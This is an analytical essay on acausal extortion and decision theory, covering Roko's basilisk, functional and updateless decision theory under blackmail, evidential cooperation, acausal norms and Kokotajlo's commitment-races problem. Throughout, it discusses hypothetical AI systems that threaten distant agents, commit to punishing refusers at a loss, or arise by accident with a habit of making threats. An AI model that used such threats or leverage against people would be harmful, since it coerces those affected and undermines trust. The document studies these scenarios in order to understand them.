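Her predictions don't have to be very accurate to give Bob a reason to pay. Suppose the threatened harm matters to him as much as losing $10,000, and she punishes whenever she predicts a refusal. If she is right 55% of the time, he faces a 55% chance of harm if he refuses and 45% if he pays. Reducing the risk by 10 percentage points is worth $1,000 to him, which is what she demands, so with slightly better accuracy he would pay. But she would be punishing nearly half of the targets who had paid, at an average cost of about $225 each.

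### Would the extorter follow through?

This arithmetic assumes that Alice presses the button when she is supposed to. But once Bob has refused, she would rather keep her $500 than press it.

Yudkowsky argued in 2014, when discussing the basilisk, that a blackmailing AI would prefer to have people believe its threat without using resources to carry it out. A target therefore needs very strong knowledge of the extorter before the threat gives him a reason to act. Besides knowing that the extorter exists and is powerful, he has to know that its way of making decisions will lead it to do the harm even when doing so no longer helps it.

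Programs that play the prisoner's dilemma have a similar problem, because each gains most by being trusted and then defecting. The FairBots avoid this by proving things about each other's code, so both sides benefit from being understood. In extortion, Bob is better off not understanding Alice, because his knowledge of her makes her threat worth making. Yudkowsky asked why anyone would go to so much trouble to give a blackmailer an incentive. Possibly Bob wants to trade with distant agents and learns about Alice's character while looking for partners, though he would have to study them in great detail.

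The usual reply to the follow-through problem is that an updateless Alice would press the button, even at a loss, if threatening and punishing refusal had looked like the best policy from the start. An updateless agent in Parfit's hitchhiker problem would likewise pay the driver after reaching town.

This is right as far as it goes, but she has another policy available, which is to bluff. If a share p of targets would comply with an Alice who means it, and a share q with an Alice who is bluffing, then meaning it brings in 1,000p − 500(1 − p) dollars per target and bluffing brings in 1,000q. Meaning it is better only if

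1,000(p − q) > 500(1 − p).

For a sincere threat to be better for the extorter than a bluff, fewer than 70% of targets must be willing to comply with a bluff if 80% would comply with a sincere threat, and fewer than 25% if 50% would. If targets can't tell the two apart, they comply with both at the same rate, and bluffing is better for the extorter unless everybody complies, in which case she never has to follow through. A target who knows he can't tell a sincere extorter from a bluffer should therefore expect a bluff. Updatelessness shows how an extorter could follow through without gaining anything in the case at hand, but the target still needs to know a lot about her.

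Even if two agents can predict each other perfectly, that might not determine the outcome. *Factors of extortion scenarios* considers Alice, who could threaten Bob, when each can simulate the other exactly. Alice might make no threat because she foresees that Bob would refuse, or Bob might give in because he foresees that Alice has committed to carrying it out. Baumann finds both outcomes equally plausible at first glance. Much depends on whether Bob's best policy is simply to refuse and whether Alice can commit first.

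An updateless extorter also has to consider that she might have been the target. Suppose that, from her starting point, Alice was equally likely to end up in either role, and that agents like her adopt whatever policy she adopts. When a target complies, $1,000 moves from one role to the other, which cancels out on average. When a target refuses, the extorter loses $500 and the target loses $10,000. A policy of extortion therefore costs her an average of $5,250 × (1 − p) per encounter, where p is the probability that the target complies, so she can at best break even. Baumann suggests that such reasoning might lead an updateless agent never to extort anyone, even if it finds itself in a position to profit.

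That conclusion holds only if Alice is strongly correlated with other potential extorters and judges her policy from a point before she knew she would be the stronger party. So the dangerous extorter is updateless enough to punish a refusal at a loss, but not so updateless that she ignores her own strength. An AI might fit this description if it started choosing policies updatelessly only after becoming powerful, because it would then have no reason to give the target's role much weight.

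### Threats among many distant agents

A threat to create suffering in Alice's region affects every distant agent who minds suffering there. If she demands concessions from all of them, each can hope that the others will concede enough to satisfy her. Each also risks giving in for nothing, because she may still carry out the threat if the others refuse. Baumann thinks this might make giving in less attractive and such threats less feasible, though he isn't confident that targets are better off when there are many of them.

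There could also be many extorters. If ten of them each demanded $1,000, paying them all would take Bob's entire $10,000 and leave him no better off than if one of them had pressed the button. Baumann calls this a "threat auction", in which extorters try to outbid each other with larger threats. He tentatively thinks such auctions don't work well, because refusing everyone becomes more attractive as the number of extorters grows. But Bob can't satisfy them all, so some might carry out their threats, which would make a failed auction worse than a single successful threat.

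Andrew Critch, who proved the result about FairBots with different search limits, thinks it is a mistake to focus on deals between pairs of agents at all. His post *Acausal normalcy* begins with the amount of computation that simulation requires. In the usual story, civilisation A simulates civilisation B to find out what B will do. But B is also simulating A, so A's simulation has to contain a simulation of A, which contains another of B, and so on. Critch says it takes much less computation for each side to write out an argument or a formal proof about the other. His example is Payor's Lemma, a short result in the logic of provability.

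Let x be the statement that everyone keeps some norm, and write □x for "x is provable". Suppose the agents' rules guarantee that □(□x → x) → x. In words, if they can prove that a proof of x would lead to x, then they keep the norm. It follows that they do keep it:

1. x → (□x → x), because if x is true, it is true whatever else holds.
2. □x → □(□x → x), because if x is provable, so is anything that follows from it.
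3. □(□x → x) → x, which is the agents' rule.
4. □x → x, from lines 2 and 3.
5. □(□x → x), because lines 1 to 3 give a proof of line 4.
6. x, from lines 3 and 5.

This proof doesn't require any agent to simulate another. That doesn't obviously hurt extorters, because if reasoning about distant agents is easy, Alice's modelling costs fall too, perhaps below the $10 limit. The lemma also works for any x, including "everyone like Bob pays Alice". Bob is protected because he has no reason to adopt the rule in line 3 for that statement, whereas many agents would gladly adopt it for a norm that benefits them all. So proofs favour arrangements that the participants want, provided that they can choose their rules freely. One commenter expected agents to keep using some simulation alongside other methods.

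Critch also argues that agents would do better to work out what distant civilisations value in general than to bargain with them one at a time. They could agree on norms in the same way, and refuse to trade with anyone who breaks them. He thinks a likely norm is respect for boundaries, such as a person's skin, the fence around a house, a firewall or a national border. Respecting a boundary means crossing it only with the consent of whoever is on the other side. At the largest scale, the norm would require civilisations that can't interact to get each other's consent before filling each other's regions with copies of themselves.

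Extortion may not break this norm, since Alice never enters Bob's region and does all her harm in her own. In Critch's closest example, an agent who is allowed to influence someone's beliefs should give them beliefs that are true and helpful. An extorter exploits the fact that her target is thinking about her, so a norm against abusing such access might cover her. But this stretches his example, and Critch puts off the argument for why boundaries matter more than other possible norms.

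A norm would also need to deter extorters. Distant agents can't arrest Alice, but they can decline to do anything for her. If they predict that she extorts, she loses whatever they would otherwise have given her, and r₁ falls. The size of the fall depends on how much she wanted from them, so this would barely deter an extorter with little interest in trade.

The most relevant objection is that norms among other agents may not protect newcomers. A commenter compared the existing population of distant agents to a jungle whose inhabitants may be in balance with one another, but what is normal for them isn't normal for "the foolish explorers it consumes". A civilisation building its first powerful AI is more like an explorer than an inhabitant. Critch agreed with much of this. He had already said that he didn't expect AI systems to discover and obey such norms automatically, and he doesn't treat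 these norms as a substitute for work on AI safety.

Other commenters raised related worries. One asked why the acausal economy would benefit from treating humans well when they have so little to contribute. Another compared the idea with cooperation through correlated decisions, and thought that the more powerful agents were, the less interest they would have in cooperating. Even the strongest agents can't be sure that nobody is stronger, which gives them some reason for restraint, but the commenter didn't see why this should exactly make up for the difference in power. That seems right, and it is especially bad for weak targets.

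Another objection was that distant agents might merge their goals into one shared set rather than settle on norms, and that many of these agents might be AIs that other civilisations had built by accident, with goals nobody intended. Critch replied that even a merger needs boundaries, because a partner could exaggerate its preferences beforehand to get a larger share. This gives agents a good reason to want protection from manipulation, but it doesn't show that they would get it.

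### Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An extorter might hold back even if nobody enforces any norms. Under evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), agents who will never meet have reason to benefit one another, because choosing to do so is evidence that similar agents elsewhere choose the same. Oesterheld (2017) introduced the idea as "multiverse-wide superrationality" in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making*.

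He starts with a game by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, in effect a twenty-player twin prisoner's dilemma. Anyone who chooses C gives each of the others $2, and anyone who chooses D gets $5. Each player gets $38 if they all choose C, but only $5 if they all choose D. In a very large universe, distant civilisations are in much the same position if they can do things that others value with little effort.

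How much correlation this takes depends on the stakes. In a two-player version, Oesterheld finds that an agent should help if

benefit to the other > benefit forgone / (P(C | C) − P(C | D)),

where P(C | C) is the chance that the other agent cooperates given that she does, and P(C | D) is the chance given that she defects. If the two make the same choice 80% of the time, the bottom line is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so helping has to be worth at least five thirds of what it costs. Perfect correlation would bring that down to one.

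Most distant agents would correlate with her much more weakly than that, or not at all. Oesterheld answers that there may be a huge number of them. If a billion agents are each 1% more likely to cooperate when she does, she can expect ten million more to cooperate. It doesn't matter that many others benefit without doing anything in return.

The same reasoning applies to threats. Oesterheld imagines a powerful civilisation whose advisers recommend destroying weaker ones and taking their resources. He argues that it should reject this advice if its decision correlates strongly enough with those of other civilisations. Similarly, if Alice makes a threat, she learns that agents like her tend to make them, perhaps against things she values. Suppose the threat would gain her $1,000, and having a similar threat carried out against her would cost her $10,000. She should then hold back if doing so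 lowers the chance of that loss by more than 10 percentage points.

Extortion differs from ECL because the harm follows if and only if the target refuses. In ECL, nobody demands anything or punishes anyone. *evidential cooperation in large worlds potential objections*, an FAQ on LessWrong, contrasts "I do this thing for you if you do this other thing for me" with a direct correlation between choices. A commenter on the FAQ noted that traders usually want to check whether the other side is cooperating, but in ECL they don't. Oesterheld says there is also no point in faking cooperation, since a half-hearted effort is evidence that others are making half-hearted efforts.

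Threats can still matter in bargaining. Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, says that coercion shouldn't be relevant to ECL because there are no explicit threats, but that it might matter in the same way as bargaining does. Agents with different goals have to settle on a compromise, and the terms depend on the disagreement point, which is what each would get without one. An agent can improve its terms by having a fallback that is bad for the other side.

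Suppose that Alice and Bob can share $100, that both get nothing if they fail to agree, and that they split the gains from agreement equally. Each gets $50. Now suppose that the fallback if they fail to agree is instead an action by Alice that costs her $10 and Bob $40. Agreement then brings in $100 and avoids $50 in losses, so each gains $75 compared with the fallback. Alice ends up with $65 and Bob with $35, so she has taken $15 from him without making a threat or carrying one out. Treutlein leaves the choice of fallback, or disagreement point, as an important open question and suggests looking at recent work on bargaining rules that resist threats.

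He also sees no principled line between ECL and acausal trade. To infer Bob's choice from her own, Alice has to consider how Bob would reason about hers, and acausal traders face the same problem of mutual prediction. If he is right, ECL can't be kept entirely separate from the conditions and commitments that make extortion possible.

ECL also may not give anyone much reason to act. The FAQ mentions unpublished work arguing that distant agents' options differ so much that ECL becomes irrelevant, though its best guess is that the problem isn't that bad. The Center on Long-Term Risk did some of the research on ECL, but its *Overview* of that research says ECL is not currently one of the charity's priorities.

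DiGiovanni (2025) raises the most damaging objection here in *Why Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds might not be action-guiding*. On his model of decision-making, agents plausibly correlate much more with those who share their values than with those who don't. Oesterheld expects a good deal of correlation between agents with different values, because they can use the same decision theory to pursue almost any goal. If DiGiovanni is right, Alice's restraint is evidence mostly about agents who want what she wants. They already had little reason to threaten the things she cares about, so she gains almost nothing by holding back.

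## Would updateless agents simply refuse?

Sceptics' best argument is that even an extorter who has no scruples and fears no reprisals needs targets who give in. Carrying out a threat costs Alice $500 and gains her nothing, so she has a reason to threaten Bob only if she expects him to pay. An acausal threat also works only if she can predict what he will do. Sceptics conclude that if Bob never pays, Alice should know that and leave him alone.

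RationalWiki's *Roko's basilisk* quotes Yudkowsky's claim that, according to the decision theories he helped develop, "rational agents ignore blackmail threats (and meta-blackmail threats and so on)".

A policy of refusing would protect updateless agents from extortion if Alice always predicted correctly and never threatened those she expected to refuse. Real extorters will make mistakes, and some might threaten regardless. It is also disputed whether refusing makes sense for someone already facing a threat.

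### What each theory does under blackmail

Soares and Fallenstein imagine an AI that has grown rich on the stock market, and a researcher who can predict it perfectly from its source code. The researcher has written a virus that would crash the market and cost each of them at least $150 million. Once released, the virus stays inactive for a day, and the AI can stop it only by paying $100 million. The researcher hates risk and will release the virus only if the AI is almost certain to pay.

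If the AI follows causal decision theory, it pays, because the virus is already out and losing $100 million is better than losing $150 million. The researcher foresees this and releases the virus. An evidential decision theorist also pays, because once the virus is out, paying is better news than refusing. Both would have been better off as agents that refuse. Before the researcher made the prediction, both would have paid for a way to bind themselves to refuse.

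Yudkowsky and Soares describe nearly the same case with different sums. A blackmailer has a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each, unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours. She runs it only if she predicts that the victim will pay. A victim who follows functional decision theory asks what would happen if their decision procedure, given the blackmail letter, produced "pay" or "refuse". If it produced "pay", the blackmailer would have predicted that and run the program, and the victim would lose $1,000. If it produced "refuse", the letter would almost certainly never have arrived. The victim therefore refuses, even after receiving the letter.

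An updateless agent reaches the same answer by choosing a policy before it takes the letter into account. Soares and Fallenstein explain that such an AI acts as if it couldn't tell whether the virus was really out or only part of the researcher's prediction. This is odd behaviour for an AI looking at a real virus, but its response in that situation is what the researcher is trying to predict.

Evidential decision theory has a further weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein show with another scheme. The AI has invested in a company and thinks there is a 0.4% chance of a scandal that would cost the AI $150 million. The researcher finds out whether there is a scandal and predicts whether the AI would pay $100 million if it received a certain message. The researcher sends the message only if there is no scandal and the AI would pay, or if there is a scandal and the AI would refuse. The message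 explains all this and asks for the money.

An evidential AI pays because, once the message has arrived, paying means there is no scandal and refusing means there is one. But the payment has no effect on whether there is a scandal. Counting the rare scandals, AIs that pay lose $100.2 million on average, and AIs that refuse lose $0.6 million. Causal and functional AIs both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. The causal AI thinks it would still have received the message and suffered the scandal, which would mean that a perfect predictor had made a mistake. The functional AI thinks the message would never have come.

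Yudkowsky and Soares tell this story with termites in place of the scandal, and point out that the evidential agent pays even if she understands herself completely. Defenders of evidential decision theory therefore can't rely on their usual answer to the smoking case, which is that an agent who understands her own motives learns nothing more from her choice. The scheme shows that a predictor can take money from an evidential agent just by choosing when to send her news, though it isn't quite extortion, since the researcher never threatens to cause the scandal.

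### How accurate does the extorter have to be?

The blackmailers in these cases are perfect predictors, at least to begin with. To see what happens with a worse one, suppose (the figures are only an illustration) that giving in costs a target $1,000 and that the harm costs him $10,000 if he refuses and the extorter follows through. She threatens exactly those she predicts will pay. If her predictions are right with probability q, a target whose policy is to pay gets threatened with probability q and loses 1,000q dollars on average. A target whose policy is to refuse gets threatened only by mistake, with probability 1 − q, and loses 10,000(1 − q) dollars. Refusing is the better policy when

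10,000(1 − q) < 1,000q,

which means that q must be above 10/11, or about 91%.

| Accuracy of prediction | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | $800 | $2,000 |
| 91% | about $910 | about $900 |
| 95% | $950 | $500 |
| 99% | $990 | $100 |

So an updateless agent doesn't simply refuse. It refuses extorters who predict well, and pays those who predict badly but threaten something terrible. Yudkowsky and Soares accept this. In their example, if the blackmailer wrongly threatens 0.09% of refusers, refusing costs $900 on average and paying costs $1,000, so the functional decision theorist refuses. At 0.11%, refusing would cost $1,100 and she would pay. (They print the higher figure as 0.011%, apparently by mistake, since refusing would then cost only $110.)

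The threshold depends on how bad the threatened harm is compared with the demand. If Alice threatened Bob with a loss of $100,000 and still asked for $1,000, refusing would be the better policy only if her predictions were right more than 99% of the time. An extorter can therefore make up for poor predictions by threatening something worse, as long as she can carry out the worse threat without losing too much herself. This is a serious gap in the sceptical argument for anyone worried about astronomical suffering, because in those cases the harm could be enormous and the demand small.

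However, the table assumes that Bob's policy has no bearing on anyone else's. Suppose that Alice is right 80% of the time about payers and refusers alike, gains $1,000 from each target who pays, and spends $500 punishing each one who doesn't. If only one agent in nine is a payer, two thirds of the agents she identifies as payers will be refusers, and she only breaks even. With fewer payers than that, she would do better to threaten nobody, even though a lone refuser among many payers does badly against her. So if Bob's choice is linked to the choices of many similar agents, he has more reason to refuse than the table suggests.

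These figures are also hard to apply to agents who never meet. The virus reacts to what the AI does, but distant Alice has only her predictions. If she threatens only the agents she predicts will pay, and never revises a prediction, she never finds anyone to punish, so her threat is empty and Bob has no reason to pay. To make the threat effective, she has to either pick her targets with a rough prediction and check them later with a better one, or harm the agents she predicts will refuse. The arithmetic above applies to an extorter who checks, although the threshold falls slightly, to 90%, because Bob can't see whether she has picked him and a policy of paying would cost him $1,000 every time. Refusing gives no protection of this kind against an extorter who harms predicted refusers.

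### The same sensitivity makes an agent a target

LessWrong's wiki entry *Roko's basilisk* notes that Roko's threat was supposed to work between agents who follow timeless or updateless decision theory. Yet Yudkowsky credits these same theories with making agents immune to blackmail.

Both claims rest on the fact that a functional or updateless Bob treats Alice's prediction as depending on his decision. Her threat can influence him only because he recognises that if he refuses, she may predict it and do the harm. But he should also recognise that she may predict his refusal and never make the threat. Which consideration matters more depends on how accurate she is and what she does when she predicts a refusal. Bob goes wrong if he considers only the first, as a frightened reader of Roko's post might.

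An evidential decision theorist is more likely to make that mistake systematically. Once it is convinced that Alice has made the threat, it pays, because paying is evidence that she won't carry it out. But since Alice can't send a letter, the agent has to convince itself by working out her policy, which depends in part on what the agent will do. Until it has finished, refusing is also evidence that she won't threaten it at all. An evidential agent might therefore refuse if it decides early, but pay if it investigates Alice thoroughly first.

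### Why causal agents are mostly out of reach

Causal decision theory does badly against the virus but well against distant Alice. A causal agent won't pay Alice because no payment can cause her to hold back, and if she knows this, she has no reason to threaten the agent. This protection depends on Alice's distance rather than on any ability to refuse extortion, so causal agents lose it as soon as the extorter is close enough for a payment to have an effect.

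Causal agents might not stay causal, though. Soares and Fallenstein consider a causal AI that knows somewill copy it and make it play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Before the copying, it rewrites itself to cooperate, because the change will cause both versions to cooperate and raise its payoff from 1 to 2. If it hasn't done this before the copying, it has no reason to do it afterward, because it regards the other version's choice as independent of its own. In general, a causal agent at time t wants its future self to choose whatever would have had the best effects as judged from time t. The modified agent does well against predictions that begin after t, but as badly as before against those that began earlier.

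A causal agent would therefore make itself sensitive to prediction when it expected others to predict it from information gathered after the change, for example by inspecting its new code. It would then refuse the researcher's virus. It would apparently still ignore Alice if she predicts it purely by reasoning about what agents in its position tend to do, because rewriting itself couldn't cause her to reach a different conclusion. Soares and Fallenstein don't discuss an extorter like that, but their analysis suggests that a causal AI could repeatedly improve itself in this way without becoming vulnerable to her extortion.

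The limit at time t also leaves a weakness, which Soares and Fallenstein illustrate with a third blackmail case. The researcher has stolen the AI's original source code, and the AI can rewrite itself before the researcher decides whether to release the virus. If the AI would bind itself to refuse, the researcher could work this out from the original code and would not release the virus. But a causal AI doesn't bind itself, because it reasons that the researcher's prediction depends on the stolen copy, whose choices it can't affect. If the copy would pay, the researcher will release the virus anyway, and the AI is better off free to pay $100 million than bound to lose $150 million. They calculate that it might give up $49 million to avoid being made to refuse.

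Choosing whole policies doesn't fix this if the agent still judges them only by their causal effects. Such an agent refuses in the original virus case but pays in this one. To refuse in both, it must also recognise that the stolen copy would make whatever decision it makes. Nobody has satisfactorily formalised this part of functional decision theory.

### Is it rational to refuse once the threat has arrived?

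Many philosophers would accept the claims so far about which agents do well but still deny that refusing is rational. Wolfgang Schwarz defends this view in *On Functional Decision Theory*. He had refereed Yudkowsky and Soares's paper for a philosophy journal and recommended major revisions, but the editors rejected it.

Suppose you have done something that would ruin you if it came out, and you can buy a blackmailer's permanent silence for $1. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting people but not infallible, and you are certain you will never face anything similar again. Schwarz thinks you should obviously pay. Functional decision theory recommends refusing, because people who refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz objects that you are already being blackmailed, so not being blackmailed "isn't something you can choose".

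Schwarz admits that this isn't much of an objection, since his opponents find paying as irrational as he finds refusing, and neither side can prove its case from neutral premises. His example also requires an extremely accurate blackmailer. If ruin is as bad as losing $1 million, a functional decision theorist refuses to pay the $1 only if the blackmailer mistakenly threatens fewer than one in a million of the people who would refuse. Nobody has met a blackmailer that accurate, so people's intuitions about the case may be about ordinary blackmailers, whom a functional decision theorist would pay too.

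Schwarz has a better argument about what it means for one theory to do better than another. Among people who are holding a blackmail letter, those who pay do better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if one also counts how rarely they receive letters. Schwarz agrees that an engineer designing an agent to do well over its whole lifetime should count this. But the best design depends on the environment, and it would be a mistake to build a functional decision theorist in a world where someone punishes them. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such worlds as unfair, because they think a fair problem should reward or punish agents only for how they behave in it. Schwarz thinks this notion of fairness is tailored to their theory. A causal decision theorist could also call Newcomb's problem unfair, because the outcome depends partly on what is already in the box.

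He also points out other ways to build an agent that refuses. A causal agent with enough pride to prefer ruining the blackmailer to paying her will refuse, and blackmailers who know this will avoid the agent. Evolution may have given people a vengeful streak for this reason. The same approach would work for an AI, without anyone having to solve the open problems in functional decision theory.

One commenter on the review defended refusal by arguing that a refuser would never receive a letter from a perfect predictor, and would receive one from a nearly perfect predictor so rarely that the case shouldn't count for much. Schwarz answered that he had imperfect predictors in mind, so the case is possible, and that he would judge a theory by its results across a wide range of problems, however the agent came to face them. Another defender, the LessWrong user dxu, argued that the person reading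 the letter might exist only hypothetically, in the blackmailer's reasoning, and that deciding to refuse makes this likely. Schwarz replied that he is sure he is real and that nothing he does could make him hypothetical.

I think Schwarz wins that exchange as far as letters are concerned, but his objection has less force against distant threats.

 

Bob receives no message from distant Alice and learns of her threat only by working out what she would do. That depends partly on what he would do, so it may still be possible for him to avoid being threatened when he decides.

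Functional decision theory has since been better received in academic philosophy. The *Journal of Philosophy* published *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020), which defends it against causal and evidential decision theory.

### Refusal as a commitment

Another reply is to think about the blackmail before it happens. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Quantum suicide decision theory and the multiverse* asks what he should plan to do if he realises that he might one day face the blackmailer with the incriminating program. Nobody has threatened him at that point, so Schwarz's objection doesn't apply yet.

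Schmied's *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* turns this into a general proposal. Everyone agrees that, if you can, you should bind yourself to refuse before an accurate blackmailer makes a prediction about you. Since you can't foresee every situation of this kind, you should commit now, once and for all, to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. Someone who keeps that commitment acts as functional decision theory recommends and doesn't pay blackmailers who predict well enough. They are cooperating with their past self, so they don't have to believe that refusing is the rational act or that their choice affects the past.

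This removes much of the disagreement, because Schwarz could accept the commitment and still call the refusal irrational. Some people on Schmied's side dislike it for the same reason. A commenter on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* objected that it concedes the dispute over what "rational" means, which the commenter considered more important than making the recommendations palatable. Another commenter told Schmied that the rational procedure to adopt needn't produce the rational act every time, just as the best moral rules can require an act that isn't the best one available. Schmied disagrees, and treats commitment theory as a starting point. The sequence *Decision theory and metaphysics* then argues that the full view needs metaphysical claims, and that those claims are true.

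Academic philosophers have a similar debate about resoluteness, which means sticking to a plan when one's current preferences favour abandoning it. Andreou's *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* surveys arguments that a rational agent can be resolute. According to some, it can be rational not to reconsider a plan, and according to others, it can be rational to follow a beneficial way of deliberating even when it leads to a choice one doesn't prefer. If either kind of argument succeeds, refusing could be rational after the letter has arrived, and showing this would not require functional decision theory.

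The commitment reading works best when the blackmailer finds out about the commitment. If Alice is in another region of the universe, Bob's commitment can't cause her to predict anything different. It helps him only if she would predict that agents like him make such commitments. To count that as a reason to commit, he has to accept the acausal influence that the commitment reading was supposed to avoid. Bob also has to decide which earlier standpoint to judge from, because the best commitment may depend on how much he imagines not knowing, including whether he would turn out to be a target or an extorter.

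### What this means for predicting AI systems

The dispute over what counts as "rational" makes little difference to forecasts about an AI that can anticipate blackmailers who predict its behavior accurately, and can commit in advance to refusing them. Schwarz allows that purely selfish agents might do better over a lifetime by following functional decision theory, and an agent following causal decision theory would also choose to commit early. Both sides should therefore expect such an AI to commit to refusing anyone who will learn of the commitment.

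If an AI is threatened before it has committed to refusing, its response depends on its decision theory. If it reasons as Schwarz recommends, it gives in, and an extorter who knows this has a reason to threaten it. If it follows functional decision theory, it refuses a good predictor even without an earlier commitment. Two AIs with the same goals could therefore fare very differently under extortion, which is why Soares and Fallenstein argue that giving an AI the right preferences isn't enough. They also doubt that developers can leave an AI to correct its own decision theory, since an AI that starts with causal decision theory would remain vulnerable to anyone who has its original code.

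Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to face such problems often, because programs are easier to copy than human brains and often easier to predict. That should help agents that refuse, since accurate prediction protects them. But it helps only if the extorter has the right version of the AI. If she bases her prediction on an old copy that would have given in, but the current system would refuse, she will make a threat that fails and may then carry it out.

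## Why might refusal fail?

A policy of refusing protects Bob only if Alice considers it before she commits to a threat. If she has already committed, or never considers how he would respond, she makes the threat anyway and he suffers the harm. This matters most for updateless agents, who can both respond to distant threats and carry them out at a loss. Neither an updateless target nor an updateless extorter will back down just because its policy has turned out badly, so whether they leave each other alone depends on what each believed when it settled its policy.

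### Commitment races

The best-known statement of the problem comes from the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, considers agents who choose entirely by expected consequences and don't care how their present options came about. He calls them "consequentialists", in a narrower sense than usual. They will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. They will also give in to a credible threat, unless they are worried enough about their reputation, because it makes no difference to them that the other side created the danger on purpose. His argument goes roughly like this:

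1. Moving first wins. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. A driver who swerves loses face, but if neither swerves, they crash. If one driver visibly throws out her steering wheel, the other can do no better than swerve. In the same way, Alice can get money out of Bob by binding herself to punish him, unless he has already bound himself to refuse.
2. "First" doesn't refer to clock time. What matters is the order in which an agent learns things and makes choices in the course of its own thinking. If Bob works out what Alice has committed to before he commits to anything himself, she has moved first, even if she lives a billion years after him.
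3. Becoming updateless amounts to making a lot of commitments at once, since the agent adopts a policy for every situation it might face. Consequentialists therefore have a strong incentive to become updateless as soon as possible.
4. Thinking longer means learning what others have already fixed. No real agent can see everything that follows from what it knows, so it has to decide how long to study game theory and other agents' programs before it commits. Anything Bob discovers along the way might tell him what Alice has committed to, and a consequentialist Bob would then adapt to it.
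5. In acausal bargaining, other agents are working out Bob's thoughts and acting on them. He can't bluff, and he is under constant pressure to commit before he thinks any further.

All the agents would be better off if everyone learned more before committing, but each gains by committing early. They may therefore make their most important decisions when they know least. Kokotajlo resolved to be updateless when he first heard about it, and says he is now glad he had no way to actually commit to anything.

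Two agents might each commit without knowing about the other's commitment, like drivers in a game of chicken who both throw out their steering wheels. Kokotajlo thinks this could make an AI with good values worse than one with pointless values. If such an AI got into fights with other value systems across the multiverse, people might wish they had built a "paperclip maximizer", an AI that cares only about making paperclips, because nobody would threaten to make people suffer in order to influence it.

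One objection is that serious threats and damaging fights are fairly rare among people today. Kokotajlo replies that an AI can bind itself just by changing its code, and that its commitments would be easier to believe than a person's, especially where others can predict it. Some AIs may also be hard to retaliate against or have little use for a reputation. And people do fight, particularly where no authority can stop them. Kokotajlo wasn't certain the problem was big, but in 2020 he added a note calling it one of the most important things to think about.

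### How many extorters would threaten a refuser anyway?

The fourth step assumes that Bob gives in once he knows what Alice has committed to. If he has a firm policy of refusing, he can learn this without changing his behaviour. But that policy might have been a bad one to adopt, depending on how many extorters would threaten him regardless.

Suppose again that paying costs Bob $1,000 and that the threatened harm would cost him $10,000. He faces one extorter, and all extorters predict perfectly. Most threaten only targets who will pay, but a share s threaten everyone and always carry out the threat against those who refuse. If Bob's policy is to pay, he loses $1,000 whichever extorter he faces. If his policy is to refuse, he loses nothing to most extorters and $10,000 to those who threaten everyone, for an average loss of $10,000 × s. Refusing therefore costs more on average than paying if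 s is above 10%.

| Share of extorters who threaten regardless | Average loss from paying | Average loss from refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1,000 | $100 |
| 5% | $1,000 | $500 |
| 10% | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| 20% | $1,000 | $2,000 |

If the other extorters predicted correctly only 95% of the time, the threshold would fall to just under 5%, because they would sometimes threaten refusers by mistake. If they predicted perfectly but threatened $100,000 of harm, the threshold would be 1%.

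The refuser can reply that s isn't fixed. Nobody would choose to become an extorter who threatens regardless unless they expected enough targets to give in. If Bob and the many agents who reason like him all refuse, extorters gain nothing from that choice, so few will make it. A LessWrong commenter made this point about agents who turn themselves into "rocks", which issue an ultimatum and can't be negotiated with. Refusing doesn't change what an existing rock does, but it makes becoming one a worse choice in the first place.

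That seems right for agents who became rocks because they had worked out how targets would respond. It applies less well to extorters who came about in other ways.

Some extorters might exist by accident. A mistake in design or training could leave an AI with a habit of making threats, even if nobody had considered whether distant targets would comply. Bob can't make such accidents rarer by refusing. But few accidents would produce an extorter that matters to him. It would have to care what happens in regions it can never reach, and it would have to predict Bob well enough to harm him only if he refused. An extorter that can't predict him that well gives him no reason to comply, so it shouldn't count towards s.

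Bob's refusal won't deter a spiteful extorter, because she finds it worthwhile to punish him even if she gets nothing from him. But if spite is her only motive, she will also want to harm him after he complies. Complying helps him only if she wants what he can give her more than she wants to hurt him.

Bad starting beliefs are a more serious problem. Suppose Alice became updateless while believing that nearly all targets give in. When she predicts that Bob will refuse, her policy still requires her to punish him. He might object that she would have expected refusals if she had thought about targets for longer, but the commitment race gave her a reason to stop thinking early. She can also be competent in other respects and have the resources to model Bob in detail. One participant in the debate over Kokotajlo's post emphasised that such an agent isn't obviously stupid, because the commitment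 looked worthwhile when she made it. He still expected such commitments to be rare, since they probably require an agent with extreme values and little to lose. Nobody can observe distant extorters, so any figure for s is a guess.

### Different starting beliefs

Martín Soto, who had worked on updatelessness with the decision theorist Abram Demski, argued in 2024 that nobody knows a satisfactory way to build an updateless agent, and that updateless agents might clash more often than other agents do. Both points count against the claim, which people sometimes make, that a given problem won't arise among superintelligences because they will be updateless.

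He starts with a problem called counterfactual mugging. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100 and give you nothing in return. If it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $1,000 − ½ × $100 = $450. An updateless agent therefore pays even after seeing heads, when paying can only lose it money.

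The same bet could be about whether the trillionth digit of pi is even. An agent who expects that bet has a reason not to let its choice depend on the digit, but knowing the digit might be useful for something else. More generally, an agent that lets its actions depend on new information can respond better to its situation, but this also gives anyone who can predict the agent a way to influence it. Soto thinks this trade-off is fundamental. Learning everything first and deciding later what to use doesn't avoid it, because that decision would depend on everything the agent had learned.

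An updateless agent makes this trade-off according to its starting beliefs, so agents with different starting beliefs will make it differently. In Chicken, an agent who starts out confident that most others are timid will commit to driving straight, and if two such agents meet, they crash. Similarly, Bob might commit to refusing because he believes extorters check for refusers, while Alice commits to threatening because she believes targets give in. Each has chosen the best policy given their beliefs, but together they get the worst outcome. Demski calls this kind of contest "a race to make the most uninformed decision".

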